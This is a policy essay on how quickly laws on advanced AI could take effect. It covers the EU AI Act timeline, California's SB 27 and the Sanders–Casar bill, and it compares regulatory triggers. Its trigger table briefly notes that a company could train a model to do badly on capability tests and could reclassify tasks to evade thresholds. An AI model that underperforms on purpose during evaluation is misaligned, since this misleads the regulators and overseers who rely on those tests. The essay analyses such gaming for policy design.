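Despite its name, the Accord does not depend on AI becoming superintelligent. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing the legal definition. Agencies can therefore use the term even for ordinary AI such as spam filters. A week before the order, Trump said the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reports.

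The order would not widen the Sanders–Casar ban, because a court would use the definition in the bill. But the order could still confuse the public. A voter who hears the president promise to win the race for superintelligence cannot tell whether he means better AI in general or the kind of system Sanders wants to outlaw.

### How long a law takes

The AI Act is the best-documented example of how long a large AI law can take.

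| Step | Date | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 0 |
| The law enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Bans on certain uses of AI apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| The Commission can fine developers of those models | August 2026 | 63 |
| Most rules for high-risk uses apply | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 |
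| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 87 |

The last two dates come from a delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025, partly because technical standards were not ready. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026.

AI also changed while legislators were writing the law. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the Commission's proposal, which had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add such rules, and they settled on the computing threshold only in December 2023.

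Suppose governments take six months to recognise transformative AI, as in the invented budget for an international agreement, and superintelligence follows transformative AI by one year. Governments would then have six months left, which is long enough for voluntary commitments like the Accord's, an executive order or a change to a contract. Any law that needs a new regulator or new technical standards would have to exist already.

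Legislators can write laws that take effect sooner. California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, would limit how quickly the largest AI companies can advance. Its main limits would apply from 1 April 2027, less than four months after its introduction (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). That date assumes that California passes the bill quickly, and the four months don't include much of the drafting, which was finished before the bill was introduced. The Sanders–Casar bill would save time by starting its pause immediately and leaving the rules for later.

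With a gap of five years, governments would have 54 months between recognising transformative AI and the arrival of superintelligence. At the EU's pace, rules for general-purpose models would start to apply three months before superintelligence, but the regulator could not fine anyone until nine months after it. The high-risk rules would apply more than two years after superintelligence. Governments could write a simpler law in time, but they would have to start work on a law as complicated as the AI Act before they recognised transformative AI.

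A gap of 25 years would leave time to complete the European process more than three times. Governments could write almost all the rules after recognizing transformative AI, then replace those that failed. Outdated definitions would be a greater danger than slow drafting. A threshold set in computing operations would probably be obsolete within a few years, so legislators would need to give somebody the power to update it. Recognition might also take far longer than six months if AI transformed one industry at a time.

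### Comparing the triggers

| Trigger | When it gives notice | What people would dispute | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training starts, possibly years before the danger | Whether large models are still the dangerous ones | Use more efficient methods, or improve a small model after its main training |
| Tested abilities | Once a model exists, often before release | Which tests matter and what score is too high | Delay the test, or train the model to do badly on it |
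| Share of AI research done by AI | Probably months or years before superintelligence | What counts as doing the research | Reclassify tasks, or keep people nominally in charge |
| Economic indicators | Late, possibly after superintelligence | How much of the change AI caused | Postpone profits by spending more (national output is much harder to game) |

A computing threshold gives the earliest notice and is the easiest to write down, which helps explain why so many bills use one. It is a poor basis for a severe duty because it will eventually cover the wrong systems. Tests of ability measure something closer to what people fear, but they work only if inspectors can test a company's best model, including any version it uses only internally.

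The share of research done by AI is the most relevant trigger for people who expect a short gap, because it measures the start of the software feedback loop. Companies already publish related figures. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) describes two disclosures from leading laboratories in a single week in September. But companies choose their own measures. Anthropic counts the research that Claude "led" (more than 26% in August), while OpenAI counts certain tasks completed by its agents (46% in October). A trigger set at 40% would appear to apply to OpenAI and not Anthropic, although the two figures measure different things.

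SB 27 is meant to avoid the problem by regulating how companies use AI in research, whatever share of the work it does. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year and have used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. These developers could use only a set percentage of their computing power for research and development. They would also have to wait after changing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) before using the model to automate research.

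Spending and computing power are easier to audit than the share of research done by AI, and the bill does not have to define superintelligence. A company might still get round the waiting period by improving the software around a model without changing its weights. Lifland and his colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. Mowshowitz (2026) also endorses it in *RTFB*, but expects "very good objections" to its main provisions. He says he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively.

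Economic indicators suit duties that can wait. A government could use them to decide when to pay people a share of AI's profits or expand support for workers who lose their jobs. Using them to decide when to inspect a laboratory would be a mistake, because even in a slow transition, national output figures arrive weeks or months late and statisticians revise them for years.
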